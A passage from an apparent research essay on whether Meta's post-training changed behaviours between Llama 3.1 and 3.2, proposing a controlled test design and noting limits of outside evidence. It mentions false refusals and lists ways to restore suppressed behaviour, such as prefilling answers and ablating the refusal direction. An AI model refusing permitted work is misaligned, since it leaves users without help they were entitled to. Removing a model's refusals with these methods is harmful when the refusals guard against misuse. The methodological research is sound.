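| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 49.3 |

The 3B model is 8.7 points behind the 8B in the base versions and 6.0 points behind in the instruct versions. For the 1B, the gap shrinks from 34.5 points to 20.1. The small models therefore scored lower before any safety training, and the later training narrowed the gap. Meta scored the base and instruct models slightly differently, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. For academic knowledge, at least, pruning and size explain the lower scores much better than fine-tuning does.

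On a test of summarising, however, the 3B instruct model scored higher than the 8B (19.0 against 17.2). Meta chose its fine-tuning data partly to improve summarising and rewriting, so training may have made up for the smaller network here.

### A fair test

A fair test would choose the behaviour and the prompts in advance, so that the tester can't search through hundreds of differences and report the most striking one. It could then proceed as follows:

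1. Check the vision model's text weights. A user of Hugging Face has posted a copy of the 11B instruct model without its image parts. A comment in the accompanying code calls it identical to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, except for eight extra entries in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. This is one person's claim, but anyone can check it by subtracting the matching matrices.
2. Measure the noise. Give every model the same prompts twice, with the same system prompt, template and temperature. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that Chen, Zaharia and Zou had reported how often one version of a model disagreed with itself when they repeated a question. The figures were 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference between versions has to be clearly larger than this kind of disagreement.
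3. Compare base with base, by showing each model a few completed examples before the question.
4. Compare instruct with instruct on the same questions.
5. Estimate the effect of size. The 1B and 3B models give a rough trend, and families such as Qwen2.5, which come in many sizes, can show whether the behaviour usually weakens in small models.
6. Try to bring the behaviour back before concluding that the model has lost it.

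The first step would be informative whether or not the text weights are identical, since Meta states that it froze the language model while training the adapter but doesn't say the same of the alignment rounds that followed. If the weights are identical, the 11B model is an ideal control for differences in the test set-up, and a general claim that Meta trained a behaviour away in Llama 3.2 would be false for the 11B. If they differ, the matrices still have the same shape, so a tester can examine the size and rank of the difference.

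Steps 3 and 4 together give an estimate of the effect of instruct training in each release. Suppose the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B attribute emotions to a cheetah in 60% and 55% of answers, and the instruct models in 50% and 20%. Instruct training then lowered the rate by 10 points in the first release and by 35 in the second. Pruning can't easily explain the extra 25 points, but they don't prove that Meta intended the change, because a smaller model may react more strongly to the same training.

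Elicitation matters for base models too. The 1B base model scored 32.2 on MMLU, not far above guessing, but the instruct version made from it scored 49.3. Meta's post-training may have added some facts, but it probably did more to teach the model to use what it already knew. A tester who looked only at the base model's score would have underestimated what the model knew. For an instruct model that avoids a subject, the natural methods are to write the first words of its answer, ablate the refusal direction, and fine-tune it on some examples while testing it on others. If the behaviour returns only after long fine-tuning, the result is ambiguous, because nobody has a control version of Llama 3.2 that never had the behaviour.

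Researchers could also search for changes that nobody thought to test for. Minder and colleagues didn't use their crosscoders to compare the two Llama releases, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's design could compare them directly.

### What only Meta's records could answer

Such a test could show that a behaviour is weaker in Llama 3.2 Instruct than one would expect from its size and base model, but not why. To find out why, an outsider would need the fine-tuning examples for both releases, the tone guidelines and the instructions to the people who wrote or judged the answers. If the Llama 3.2 data contained many new examples of a model declining to discuss its own feelings, Meta probably meant to change that behaviour. If there were none, the change would more likely be a side effect.

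Meta hasn't stated plainly whether the models that supplied the logits were base or instruct versions, or whether it filtered the new pretraining text differently. If they were instruct versions, some of Llama 3.1's safety training could have entered the Llama 3.2 base models. Comparing the base models of the two releases would then no longer show what the models were like before safety training. If Meta released checkpoints from each round of training, others could see when a behaviour changed, and a full training transcript would let a verifier check parts of Meta's account.

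Undisclosed training data and procedures also limited *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce false refusals. The official instruct versions of its models varied widely in their refusals, but the study couldn't trace the differences to a cause. It therefore ran its main experiments on base models, where the researchers controlled the safety training. Researchers could do the same with Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 by giving both base models identical instruct training. This would show how much of any difference between the two versions comes from the base models, but not what Meta's own instruct training contained.
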